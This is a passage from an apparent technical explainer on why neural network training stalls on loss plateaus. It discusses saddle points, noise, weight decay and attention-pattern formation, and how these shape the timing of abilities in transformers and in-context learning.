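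The batch-size result is weaker than this factor suggests. The smallest batch size had the longest wait, but batches of 512 needed more examples than the noisier batches of 128 or 256. The learning-rate result does not isolate the effect of noise, because a higher rate also makes every step larger. Sahasrabudhe suggests adding noise directly to the gradient to separate the two effects but did not run that experiment.

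Most of these figures also come from a single seed. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait was 22 to 71 percent of the mean. With K = 10, the average wait was 5,950 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, 9,867 at 0.005 and 8,533 at 0.007, so it didn't rise steadily with the learning rate. Chance alone could easily produce a factor of 1.8, but probably not a factor of 3.6.

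The two-weight network shows how noise could delay an escape. Near the saddle, the average gradient makes each weight grow at a rate of 1 times the other. Suppose this multiplier is 6 on half of the batches and −4 on the other half, which still averages 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step multiplies equal weights by either 1.6 or 0.6. One step of each kind leaves them at 0.96 of their original size, so in a typical run they shrink towards the saddle even though the average gradient points away from it. At a learning rate of 0.01, the factors are 1.06 and 0.96, and the weights grow. This noise is proportional to the weights, so it fades near the saddle and can't push the network off it the way noise of a fixed size would.

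Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, behave similarly. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) derived a formula in which the noise along each component of the target vanishes when the network has learned none of that component. The derivation assumes that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target. In simulations, networks trained with noise learned the components in the same order as those trained without it, but more slowly. This supports the idea that noise delays learning, though the plateaus also occur without noise.

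Sahasrabudhe tested seven possible explanations in all, and counts six as ruled out and the last as inconclusive:

| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients from different strings cancel | The wait grows with the number of strings | No dependence |
| A barrier surrounds the partial solution | Noise shortens the wait | Noise seemed to lengthen it |
| The network learns the strings one by one | It has solved some strings halfway through the wait | It had solved none of 200 |
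| Wrong labels push the network off the plateau | Wrong labels shorten the wait | The wait was up to 16 times longer |
| More candidates make the task slower | The wait grows with K | No effect at a fixed dataset size |
| The task needs no nonlinear computation | A linear network also escapes | It stayed at log K |
| Curvature becomes more uneven with K | The ratio of eigenvalues grows with K | No clear trend |

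Two of these tests are less decisive than they look. Wrong labels add noise but also make the selector less informative, so either effect could explain the longer wait. The number of strings can be irrelevant only if the dataset size stays fixed, because with a fixed K, more strings mean more data.

### Saddle-to-saddle learning

Many networks pass near several saddle points in turn, a pattern called *saddle-to-saddle learning*. The loss plateaus near each one and falls quickly in between. The two-weight network shows why this can happen. If the correct output is σs instead of s, the weights grow at a rate of σ and the plateau lasts roughly ln(1/ε)/σ, so a part of the task with a tenth of the signal takes about ten times as long to learn. When a task has many parts with different signal strengths, the network learns the strong ones first, then plateaus before it learns the weak ones. In a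 task with a latent step, the final step would be the strong part, because learning it lowers the loss even when the network is guessing the latent step.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that large networks inherit the stationary points of smaller ones. If a small network's gradient is zero, and one of its units is copied and the unit's output weight divided between the two copies, the larger network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. Training a network with a hundred units can therefore stop at the best solution with one unit. The paper also proves that identical units receive identical gradients and so stay identical, which keeps a wide network behaving like a narrow one. Both results apply to neurons, convolutional filters and attention heads.

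Their account of how training moves from one of these points to the next is partly heuristic, and it is most precise for two-layer linear networks that start with small weights. If one component of the target is twice as strong as another and the weights start at about 10⁻⁶, the weights for the weaker component have reached only about 10⁻³ when those for the stronger one reach order 1.

Depth can lengthen the wait much more than weak signals do. With three small weights in a row instead of two, each grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If the weights start at size ε, the wait is then about 1/ε instead of ln(1/ε). For a start of 0.001, that is about 1,000 units instead of 6.9. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* proves that this pattern also holds for a class of nonlinear networks. The wait grows as ln(1/ε) with two small layers and as (1/ε)^(r − 2) with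 r small layers, where r is at least three. In both cases, it is inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between input and target. Experiments with one to six small layers agreed closely with the theorem.

The theorem applies only when that correlation is above zero, which excludes many latent steps. In the clothing task, for example, neither digit is informative alone, so the network has no linear signal to amplify. The theorem explains why small weights delay learning, but it doesn't predict how long these plateaus last.

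Not every task produces a series of plateaus. The same theory shows that a network with a single output number can begin learning several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle. Sahasrabudhe looked for successive plateaus using two selectors, one that chose among five groups of answers and one that chose among the four answers in each group. The loss stalled at log 20 and then fell almost to zero, without a second plateau at the level expected if the network had resolved only one selector.

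Other proofs show that a network can start learning the target before the loss falls. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) proves that the network's directions begin to line up with those of the target early, after a time that doesn't depend on the size of the initial weights. The loss falls later, after a time proportional to the logarithm of one over that size. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) proves that some two-layer nonlinear networks can find every relevant input direction while the loss is nearly constant. That proof assumes normally distributed inputs, exact gradients and specially chosen targets, and it may require very large networks.

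Mathematicians know less about the later plateaus. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the best direction for leaving the first saddle concentrates the deeper layers on a few directions, but their theorem covers only that escape. Even for fully connected two-layer linear networks, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) only conjectures that training adds one component at a time. For transformers on tasks with a latent step, the evidence for saddles comes mostly from measurements.

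*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives one reason to expect saddles rather than local minima in large networks. It proves that when a network is at a saddle and one of its neurons is split in two, every resulting stationary point is also a saddle. Splitting a neuron at a local minimum usually creates some saddles too. Extra width can therefore add a direction that lowers the loss at a point where a smaller network would be stuck.

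### What weight decay does

Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, can remove the downhill direction from the saddle. Its classic form, an L2 penalty, adds λ(u² + v²)/2 to the loss of the two-weight network. Near the saddle, equal weights then grow at a rate of 1 − λ instead of 1, which makes the wait longer. If λ is 1 or more, they don't grow at all, and the saddle becomes a local minimum. With three weights in a row, any positive λ makes the saddle a local minimum, because equal weights grow only if they start above roughly λ. If all three weights start at 0.001 and λ is 0.01, they shrink to zero and the network never learns to use the selector.

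The same thing can happen in larger networks. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) explains that an L2 penalty raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by the same amount, so directions that curved slightly downward can start to curve upward. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes deep linear networks in which the penalty can create several local minima, each with a different accuracy. In that case, more training wouldn't help without also reducing the penalty.

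However, the optimiser matters here. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ₂-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) derives a condition under which the best solution for a penalised two-layer network has all weights at zero. In its experiments, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent collapsed to zero as predicted, but those trained with Adam or AdamW did not. Part of the reason may be that AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, but no theory yet explains the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues used AdamW, as did Sahasrabudhe, so the simple calculation is a poor guide to their networks.

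In grokking, stronger weight decay shortens the wait before accuracy on new examples jumps. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, with three seeds for each setting. Accuracy on new examples jumped after about 147,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and after 8,900 with a weight decay of 1. In an empirical fit over six settings, the wait was roughly proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23. Without weight decay, none of the three runs improved within 50,000 steps, but they might have improved later, since the runs with weight decay of 0.1 and 0.2 also needed more than 50,000.

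These results are compatible with the two-weight calculation. A network that is about to grok already fits its training examples, so they put little further pressure on the weights, and weight decay can favour a simpler rule that also fits them. At a partial solution, the pressure to improve still comes from the examples, and weight decay may work against it. In the clothing task, slightly fewer runs succeeded with stronger weight decay, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

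## What changes inside the network while the score stands still?

While the loss of the two-weight network looks flat, its weights are growing exponentially. A real network has too many weights to follow this way, but researchers can follow its attention map on tasks where they know in advance which positions it should read. Gopalani and Hu did this with small transformers and found that attention starts moving towards the right positions well before the score improves (NeurIPS 2025).

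### Tasks with a known attention map

Their main task is a moving-window sum. The input is sixteen numbers, x₁ to x₁₆, each drawn at random from 1 to 16. After a separator, the network has to write sixteen outputs:

y₁ = x₁,  yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17 for i ≥ 2

An input that starts 9, 12, 3 therefore gives 9, 4, 15. The network was a transformer with one layer, one head and linear attention. It soon learned to copy the first number but got most of the other outputs wrong until the loss suddenly dropped. The most common sum is 0, by a small margin, so a network that copies the first number and writes 0 everywhere else gets about 12 percent of the outputs right.

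Gopalani and Hu found partial solutions on several other tasks:

| Task | What the network must write | What it does on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-window sum | Sums of neighbouring numbers | Copies the first number correctly |
| Running sum | The total so far at each position | Copies the first number correctly |
| Addition | The sum of two numbers of up to four digits, last digit first | Gets the final carry right |
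| Permutation | The input numbers in an order that the prompt specifies | Writes the right numbers in the wrong order |
| Histogram | How often each input number occurs | Writes the same count almost everywhere |

The permutation task is the closest example of a network guessing a latent step. The network can already copy numbers from the input but doesn't use the specified order to choose which one to copy. In the first three tasks, the network just gets the easiest output right. When the task is only to copy or reverse the input, the plateau is too short to show a partial solution.

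### Three measures of hidden change

*Attention progress* is the share of all attention that goes to the correct positions. Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight with which position i reads position j, and let Ω be the set of pairs (i, j) in the correct map. Then

attention progress = Σ_(i,j)∈Ω |Aᵢⱼ| / Σ_(i,j) |Aᵢⱼ|

The formula uses absolute values because linear attention allows negative weights. On the moving-window sum, the model should attend only to the one or two numbers each output depends on. Attention progress rose from near 0 to about 0.8 during training. Much of this rise was gradual, including a clear increase between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

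*Repetition frequency* is the share of outputs that equal the next one:

ρ = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ₊₁]

Here n is the number of outputs, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. After roughly 50 steps of training, the network's outputs repeated about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for correct answers to the moving-window sum.

The third measure compares the network's internal states at different output positions. If hᵢ is the list of activations at position i, the cosine similarity of two positions is

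cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) = hᵢ·hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. Averaged over all output positions except the first, the similarity rose to about 0.95 early in training. Gopalani and Hu call this "representation collapse". The collapse appeared just after the attention layer and not before it, so that layer was making the positions alike. Repetition and similarity were both much lower before training began, and both fell again as attention progress rose.

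Guessing from the prior may largely explain these two symptoms. On the moving-window sum, every output after the first has the same prior, so a network that ignores the inputs should make the same prediction at each of those positions. If it always writes its most likely token, it will repeat itself. The running-sum task fits this explanation. Neighbouring outputs always differ there because no input is 0, and the stalled network kept returning to a few tokens but didn't write the same one twice in a row.

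Gopalani and Hu suspect that models tend more generally toward repetitive outputs because these are easy to learn. When they changed the task so that the correct output was x₁ repeated sixteen times, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

### Supplying one part at a time

Attention progress could rise before the score without causing the score to improve. To test whether it is a cause, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant c during training. With c = 10 from the start, the network learned the task sooner, and the similarity between positions peaked briefly at about 0.6. Introducing the multiplier at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. With c = 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer.

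Linear attention makes this experiment harder to interpret. Unlike softmax weights, linear attention weights don't have to add up to 1, so multiplying some of them by ten also makes the signal from those positions ten times stronger and increases the gradients for the corresponding attention scores. The network may therefore have learned faster partly because the signal was stronger, not only because its attention was better directed.

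A second experiment avoids this problem. Gopalani and Hu trained a network to the end, froze some of its parts, and trained the rest again from random weights:

| Frozen parts from the trained network | Plateau in the second run |
|---|---|
| Embeddings and the query and key matrices | None |
| Embeddings and all attention matrices | None, and slightly faster learning |
| The feed-forward block, which processes each position separately | Yes |
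| Embeddings and the output layer | Yes |

The embeddings are the vectors that represent the input tokens. They had to be frozen along with the attention matrices because those matrices work only with the embeddings they were trained on. The last row shows that good embeddings alone can't explain the improvement.

In the two-weight network, starting either weight at its final value of 1 would remove the plateau, because the other weight would immediately receive a strong gradient. In the transformer, only starting with a finished attention map removed the plateau. This is good evidence that the slow learning of attention kept the network on the plateau in this task.

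### Why attention is slow to learn

Gopalani and Hu leave this question open, but the arithmetic of their task suggests part of an answer. If the network reads only one of the two numbers it has to add, the other could be anything from 1 to 16, so sixteen of the seventeen possible answers remain equally likely. Even perfect use of that number would lower the loss only from 2.83 to 2.77 nats. Almost all of the reduction in loss comes from reading both numbers and adding them correctly.

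Attention also depends on the layers that use its output. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved this for a simple transformer that must detect whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. The network has to learn which symbol matters from labelled examples. If attention takes one training step before the output layer has learned anything, there is always some target symbol that the network can't learn to detect reliably, however well the output layer trains afterwards. Training succeeds if the output layer takes the first step, attention takes the second, and the output layer then trains to the end.

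This agrees with the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, in which attention receives no signal until the output weight has started to grow. It also means that attention is a bottleneck only in a limited sense, because a finished attention map removes the plateau but training attention before the other layers may not.

Learning the prior can even make attention less useful for later learning. Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer on invented biographies and saved its attention maps at several points. They trained a second transformer from scratch, replacing its attention maps throughout with those from one of the saved checkpoints. With maps from after the first network's plateau, the second network had no plateau. With maps from step 500 or 1,000, it learned more slowly than with maps from an untrained network.

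This seems to be because guessing from the prior requires a network to read what kind of fact comes next, but not whose biography it is. Attention to the person's name was low during this early phase and rose throughout the plateau. The stalled networks in the clothing task had a similar problem.

### Collapse in language models

Gopalani and Hu also looked for repetition and collapse in two families of language models whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout training. They had the models answer 100 science questions in eight tokens each. In four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity between positions was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many replies were a single token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and had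 fallen to about 0.43 by step 600.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found the same early collapse with a different measure, the number of directions that a model's internal states effectively use. They also observed repetitive outputs at this stage. But the models' loss fell almost continuously, with no plateau during the collapse.

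Collapse and repetition are common early in training, but they don't show that a language model is stuck. Both disappeared very early, while abilities that depend on a latent step can take much longer to appear. Gopalani and Hu didn't measure attention progress in the language models, and nobody knows the correct attention map for ordinary text.

### A copying ability with two parts

Researchers know what attention a model needs to continue a repeated sequence, because the task is simple. After A B C A B, a language model should predict C, because C followed B earlier. Transformers usually do this with two attention heads in different layers. At each position, a *previous-token head* attends to the token just before it, so the position of C carries the information "came after B". At the second B, an *induction head* then attends to that position and copies C as the prediction.

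Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured both heads in public checkpoints of five Pythia models. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the induction score was 0.019. The models' advantage on repeated random text was only 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93 and the advantage was 9.7 nats. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2 likewise had a previous-token head but not the ability to predict repeated text.

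Howe also trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The previous-token head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before the copying ability appeared. The best threshold on the training loss gave only 50 steps of warning. Networks whose previous-token head formed earlier also learned to copy earlier (rank correlation 0.98).

But the previous-token head can form without the copying head. Howe designed another language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats, and prevented copying from developing in ten training runs. The previous-token head formed in all ten. An attention pattern is therefore a sign of progress towards an ability only if that pattern has no other use in the network.

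### Abilities that appear at random times

Baherwani and colleagues asked whether other abilities of language models also depend on learning particular attention patterns. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds per size. Most of these models come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the original Pythia suite and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds.

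Individual abilities were much less stable. Baherwani and colleagues tested each ability with a single prompt and counted it as learned when the correct next token became the model's most likely prediction. One prompt gave a string ending in 9, then repeated it without the 9, and the model had to supply the missing digit. All ten seeds learned this at the two largest sizes, but some seeds of the smaller models never did. Seeds varied widely in when they learned, and larger models learned earlier on average.

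The other prompts required a model to complete a word it had seen earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. In each case, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. The checkpoints were at least 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the increase could have been gradual between them.

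### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

Removing a head from a finished model shows whether that model needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that this doesn't show that the head's formation produced the ability. The heads involved can also change during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) studied three models of about a billion active weights and found that the induction heads that formed early overlapped by only about a third with those in the finished models.

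Baherwani and colleagues therefore compared the first checkpoint that had an ability with the one just before it. They gave both the same prompt and replaced one head's attention map in the earlier model with the map from the later one. The earlier model kept its own weights and value vectors, so the replacement changed only how strongly the head attended to each position. The researchers ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then replaced the maps of the top sixteen together.

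This *attention patching* closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. Replacing fewer heads helped less, so no single head accounted for the ability. For the copying prompt, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy. At the earlier checkpoint, both had attended roughly evenly to all positions.

The result shows that the earlier model could already produce the right answer if its attention pointed to the right place, so the final step was ready before the latent step. It doesn't show that the earlier model was only one small change away from learning the ability. On the moving-window sum, the correct attention map is the same for every input, so supplying it reveals nothing about the numbers. In the copying prompt, the map depends on the text, and a map that points to the 9 already contains the result of finding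 the match, which is the difficult part of the task.

The researchers also chose the sixteen heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the improvement, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would on a new prompt. They checked whether other copying prompts relied on the same heads in the 410-million-weight models. On average, the heads shared between two prompts made up 23 percent of all the heads selected for either, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. The ability also appeared at different times for different prompts.

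### What makes a pattern hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks so that they could control which attention pattern was correct. One was the task in which each output bit is the parity of a few input bits. The loss on this task fell in a series of drops, and each drop came when the network learned which input bits one output depends on. During one drop, two attention heads became sharply focused, and together they covered the input bits for that output.

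The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the sixteen input bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of sixteen but 12,870 to choose eight, and knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no information about their parity. With eight relevant bits, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores at the correct positions, it learned the task in under 1,000.

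The second task used rows of cells, in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The pattern is simple, but the right cells are harder to find in a longer row. With 512 cells per row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When attention scores were raised to help the networks, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

These networks used softmax, which keeps the total attention weight at 1, so raising some attention scores lowered the weights elsewhere. This makes the result stronger than the one from the similar experiment with linear attention, where the total could grow. Adding attention heads also helped on both tasks, as long as each head was large enough. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, which could be one reason larger language models acquire abilities earlier.

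### Scores that split into solved and unsolved

If learning times vary and training stops at a fixed point, some runs will end after the jump and others before it, so their final scores will form two groups with few runs in between. This happened in the clothing task, where the stalled runs recovered with longer training. The unsuccessful Pythia seeds may also have needed more time, although the smallest models may have been unable to learn some abilities at all.

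Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied such splits with many more seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some seeds did well on the longer numbers and others failed almost completely. As the networks grew, the share of successful seeds and the average accuracy rose mostly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network per size could mistake this for a sudden change in what larger networks can learn.

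They found a similar split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, each time continuing training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. When 10 percent of the data was MMLU questions, one group of models scored near 0 and another scored 25 percent or more. When the share was above 20 percent, all 80 models scored around 25 percent or higher.

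Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so a score near zero, as in the lower group, means that the model failed to give a valid answer. It had not learned the final step, so it had not reached a partial solution like the one in the clothing task. A model at 25 percent was much closer to a partial solution, because it had learned to answer in the right form but did no better than guessing on the content.

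Zhao and colleagues checked whether the split came from scoring answers as right or wrong. The split remained when they used the loss on the correct answers instead, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss of the same models formed one smooth group, so it did not reveal the split.

Their third task, turning statements into questions, shows that a split can also have a cause unrelated to plateaus. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network could form a question by moving the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't", or the main one, "does". Only moving the main one gives correct English, but both rules fit all the questions in the training data. Across 80 seeds, some networks learned one rule and some the other. A network with the wrong rule already got every part of its training questions right, so the training loss did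 little to correct it.

### How far the attention account reaches

Most of this evidence comes from tasks whose main difficulty is finding the right place to read, such as copying, continuing a list and adding two neighbouring numbers. Baherwani and colleagues note that their language models had fewer than a billion weights and that they tested elementary abilities. Nobody has yet shown that patching attention would bring out an ability such as solving a multi-step mathematics problem, where the model has to compute intermediate results that are not in the prompt.

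Even in the clothing task, the network still has to compare the digits after finding them. Zucchet and colleagues found the same progression from prior to plateau to knowledge when they replaced attention with recurrent layers, which pass information along the sequence without an attention map.

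## What happens when the missing step has to be inferred from the prompt?

In the clothing task, the rule for choosing a garment never changes, so a network can store it in its weights. In-context learning often has no fixed rule. One prompt may pair countries with their capitals and the next with their currencies. The latent step is to infer the pairing from the examples, and the final step is to apply it to the last item in the prompt, the *query*.

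A model can avoid the latent step in two ways. It can ignore the examples and give the answer that is best on average over all prompts, or it can pick at random among the labels in the prompt. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) observed the first directly in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*. Their prompts listed inputs x with outputs w·x, where w was a list of numbers that varied between prompts and averaged μ. During the plateau, the model's predictions closely matched μ·x, the best guess without using the examples. When training mixed two kinds of task, the model on the plateau gave the best average answer for whichever kind the prompt contained.

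### A chain with two symbols

A *Markov chain* is a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Take a chain of As and Bs that repeats the previous symbol with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Both symbols are equally common in the long run, so a model that only counts them gives each a probability of one half. Its loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats. A model that uses the previous symbol gives a repeat its true probability of 0.9, and its loss is

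−(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.325 nats

Training can pause at the first value before it reaches the second.

If every sequence came from this chain, the model could store the 0.9 in its weights. Suppose instead that half of the sequences come from a second chain, which switches with probability 0.9. The latent step is now to infer which chain produced the sequence. A model that skips this step can't use the previous symbol to predict the next one, because repeats and switches are equally common overall, so its loss stays at 0.693. Each repeat in the prompt multiplies the odds of the first chain by nine, so three repeats in a row make the first chain 729 times as likely as the second.

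Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on a harder version, in which every sequence comes from a chain with its own random probabilities. The models' predictions were uniform at first. They then matched how often each symbol had occurred in the prompt, and later changed quickly to match how often each symbol had followed the current one. Counting symbols lowers the loss because most random chains favor one symbol. For example, a chain that repeats A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6 produces A 80 percent of the time. On this chain, the loss is 0.693 nats for a uniform guess, 0.500 for counting symbols and 0.395 for using the current symbol to predict the next.

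### Why training can pause on a shorter history

A *k-gram predictor* finds earlier places in the sequence where the same k − 1 symbols appeared as the most recent k − 1, and counts which symbols came next. With k = 1, it only counts how often each symbol has appeared, and with k = 2, it uses the previous symbol. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved that when the data require an n-gram predictor, k-gram predictors with k < n are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero.

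Their proof concerns a simplified two-layer transformer. Each head in the first layer copies the symbol a fixed distance back, and the second layer attends to earlier positions whose history matches the current one. Switching off the heads for older symbols turns the n-gram predictor into a k-gram one. A switched-off head and the second-layer weights that would use its output then both stay at zero, because each gets zero gradient while the other is zero, as with u and v at the saddle of the two-weight network.

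The model still makes errors at such a point, but they cancel. For any weight θ, the gradient is the average of

(predicted probabilities − true probabilities) · ∂ log(predicted probabilities)/∂θ

In the chain that repeats with probability 0.9, a model that always predicts one half gives A a probability that is 0.4 too low after an A and 0.4 too high after a B. If the second factor doesn't depend on the previous symbol, these errors average to zero. Varre and colleagues showed that this holds for any history length if the predictions are right on average for each short history and the second factor depends only on that history and the chain.

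Their simplified transformer meets these conditions exactly only in a limit. Let T be the length of the sequence and c the scale of the attention weights. Up to constant factors, the size of the gradient at the k-gram point is

√c · E‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖² + T√c · e^(−c)

where p̂ₖ is the prediction from counting and pₖ is the true probability given the same short history. Both terms vanish as T and c grow in proportion. The paper gives an exponential rate for the first term, but the squared error of a counted frequency normally falls only in proportion to 1/T. The gradient still vanishes in the limit, but at ordinary sequence lengths it may be some way from zero.

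The theorem doesn't establish whether training reaches these points, how long it stays there, or whether the loss falls in some direction from them. It also assumes unlimited data and no weight decay. In the experiments, training did reach these points. Varre and colleagues trained the simplified model on sequences of 32 symbols in which each symbol depends on the previous two. Attention in both first-layer heads was uniform at first. On the next plateau both heads attended to the previous symbol, and the loss fell again when one shifted to the symbol two places back. When each symbol depended on the previous three, the plateaus lay at the losses the researchers had calculated for the shorter predictors.

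The trained model differed from the construction in the theorem. Its second head copied the first instead of switching off, though Varre and colleagues argue that their result covers this case too. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes a similar first stage in GPT-2-style models trained on an artificial grammar. The loss in that stage matches the loss calculated for a trigram predictor, and the grammar's hidden variables become readable in the activations only later.

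### Picking among the labels shown

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) gives an earlier account of the other way of avoiding the latent step. Each prompt contained eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and then a query from the same class as one of the items. In the main test, the classes were new and their labels random, so the network could answer only by finding the matching item and copying its label, as an induction head does.

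The network first learned to name one of the labels in the prompt. This raises accuracy from 1/32 (about 3 percent) to 1/8 (12.5 percent) and lowers the loss from log 32 to log 8 (3.47 to 2.08 nats). The query's attention to the labels grew during this slow phase, but the network linked labels to their items only when accuracy jumped.

On some tasks, accuracy plateaus a second time, when the model uses only part of the prompt. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on three mappings from items to labels. The query never appeared among the examples in the prompt, so the model had to infer which mapping applied and then recall the query's label under that mapping. Accuracy stalled at 30 to 40 percent while the model ignored the examples, and again at about 75 percent while it attended to the labels but not to the items they belonged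 to.

A model can use the labels alone to rule out answers. Suppose there are only two mappings, and each gives every item a different label. A label already in the prompt then can't be the query's answer. If the prompt happens to include the label the wrong mapping would give the query, only the right answer is left. With nine items and four examples, this happens half the time and raises accuracy from 50 to 75 percent.

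When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model several attention heads, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A smooth accuracy curve therefore doesn't rule out stages inside the network.

### Does the partial solution help or get in the way?

Reddy tested whether the network needs the slow phase by removing its benefit. The task had only eight possible labels, and every prompt contained all of them, so naming a label from the prompt was no better than chance. Only two of six runs learned the task, while the other four moved slowly towards a worse solution.

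A simplified model suggests why. If there are L possible labels and the prompt shows N of them, the slope of the loss with respect to the output layer's weight is initially

−(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

For 32 labels with eight shown, the slope is −0.044, so the output layer starts learning immediately. When L equals N, the slope is zero, and the starting point is a saddle with the full solution on one side and a worse one on the other. Picking labels at random teaches the output layer to turn a label from the prompt into an answer, and attending to the right label helps only after that. In a further test on a small version of the network, Reddy prevented the query from favoring labels over items in its attention, and the jump still occurred. The slow phase was therefore probably useful because of what the output layer learned, not where attention went.

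For Markov chains, however, Edelman and colleagues found signs that a partial solution can delay the full one. When they changed the training sequences so that counting symbols gave no advantage, the models learned to use the previous symbol sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. A partial solution may help only if it trains something that the full solution needs. Counting symbols works with even attention over the whole sequence, which the model later has to give up.

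A model also does not always need to learn a partial solution first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer with 19 parameters, three of which form an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head emerged just as before, or slightly sooner.

### When the model stops reading the query

In *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) investigated which part of the model fails during the plateau. They used images of objects that vary in six properties, such as color, shape and size. In each prompt, one hidden property determines the labels, and a mapping turns its values into label numbers. The property and the mapping change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer both from the examples. It also has to read the query image. The researchers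 call reading the query the *weights component*, because it depends only on the weights, and inferring the property and mapping from the examples the *context component*.

A model can get worse at the final step while it is stuck on the latent one. The stalled models in the clothing task read the query well and failed only to infer the rule, but the models here also read the image poorly. When the mapping varied freely, probes recovered the image's properties less accurately than before training, and the score stayed below that starting value throughout. Across tasks of different difficulty, a lower score went with a longer plateau, in a roughly linear relation. Fu and colleagues suggest that reading the image brings little benefit until the model can infer the rule, so training does not push the model to read it better.

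They then tried four changes to training:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A few epochs with a fixed mapping at the start | The first plateau disappeared |
| A fixed mapping in half of the data throughout | No pronounced plateau |
| An extra loss for reading all six properties of each image | Much faster learning |
| An extra loss for identifying the hidden property | Very little benefit |

With the half-and-half mixture, a model with 6.7 million weights was about as accurate after 20 epochs as a model twice its size after 50 epochs of ordinary training. None of these changes alters how attention works, unlike NormSoftmax, which had helped on the Omniglot characters.

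In the last row, the extra loss taught the model which property mattered but not which label went with each value of that property. The answer depends on both, so the result does not show that teaching the latent step is useless. The benefits of a fixed mapping also appeared more slowly in text. On a task built from movie-review sentences, the mixture was worse than ordinary training for the first 30 epochs and clearly better only after about 35.

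Training on other tasks at the same time can shorten the plateau even more. Kim and colleagues trained transformers on one to six in-context tasks at once, keeping the total number of examples per step the same. A transformer trained only on linear regression took 35,600 steps to leave the plateau, while one also trained on five other tasks took 1,900. A transformer trained only on the parity of two hidden input bits was still on the plateau after a million steps, but one also trained on the five other tasks left it after 2,300. These figures are averages over three seeds. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to structure the tasks share, which lets progress on one help the others. One exception was a task based on random automata, which shortened the plateaus of other tasks but not its own.

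### Splitting accuracy into sub-skills

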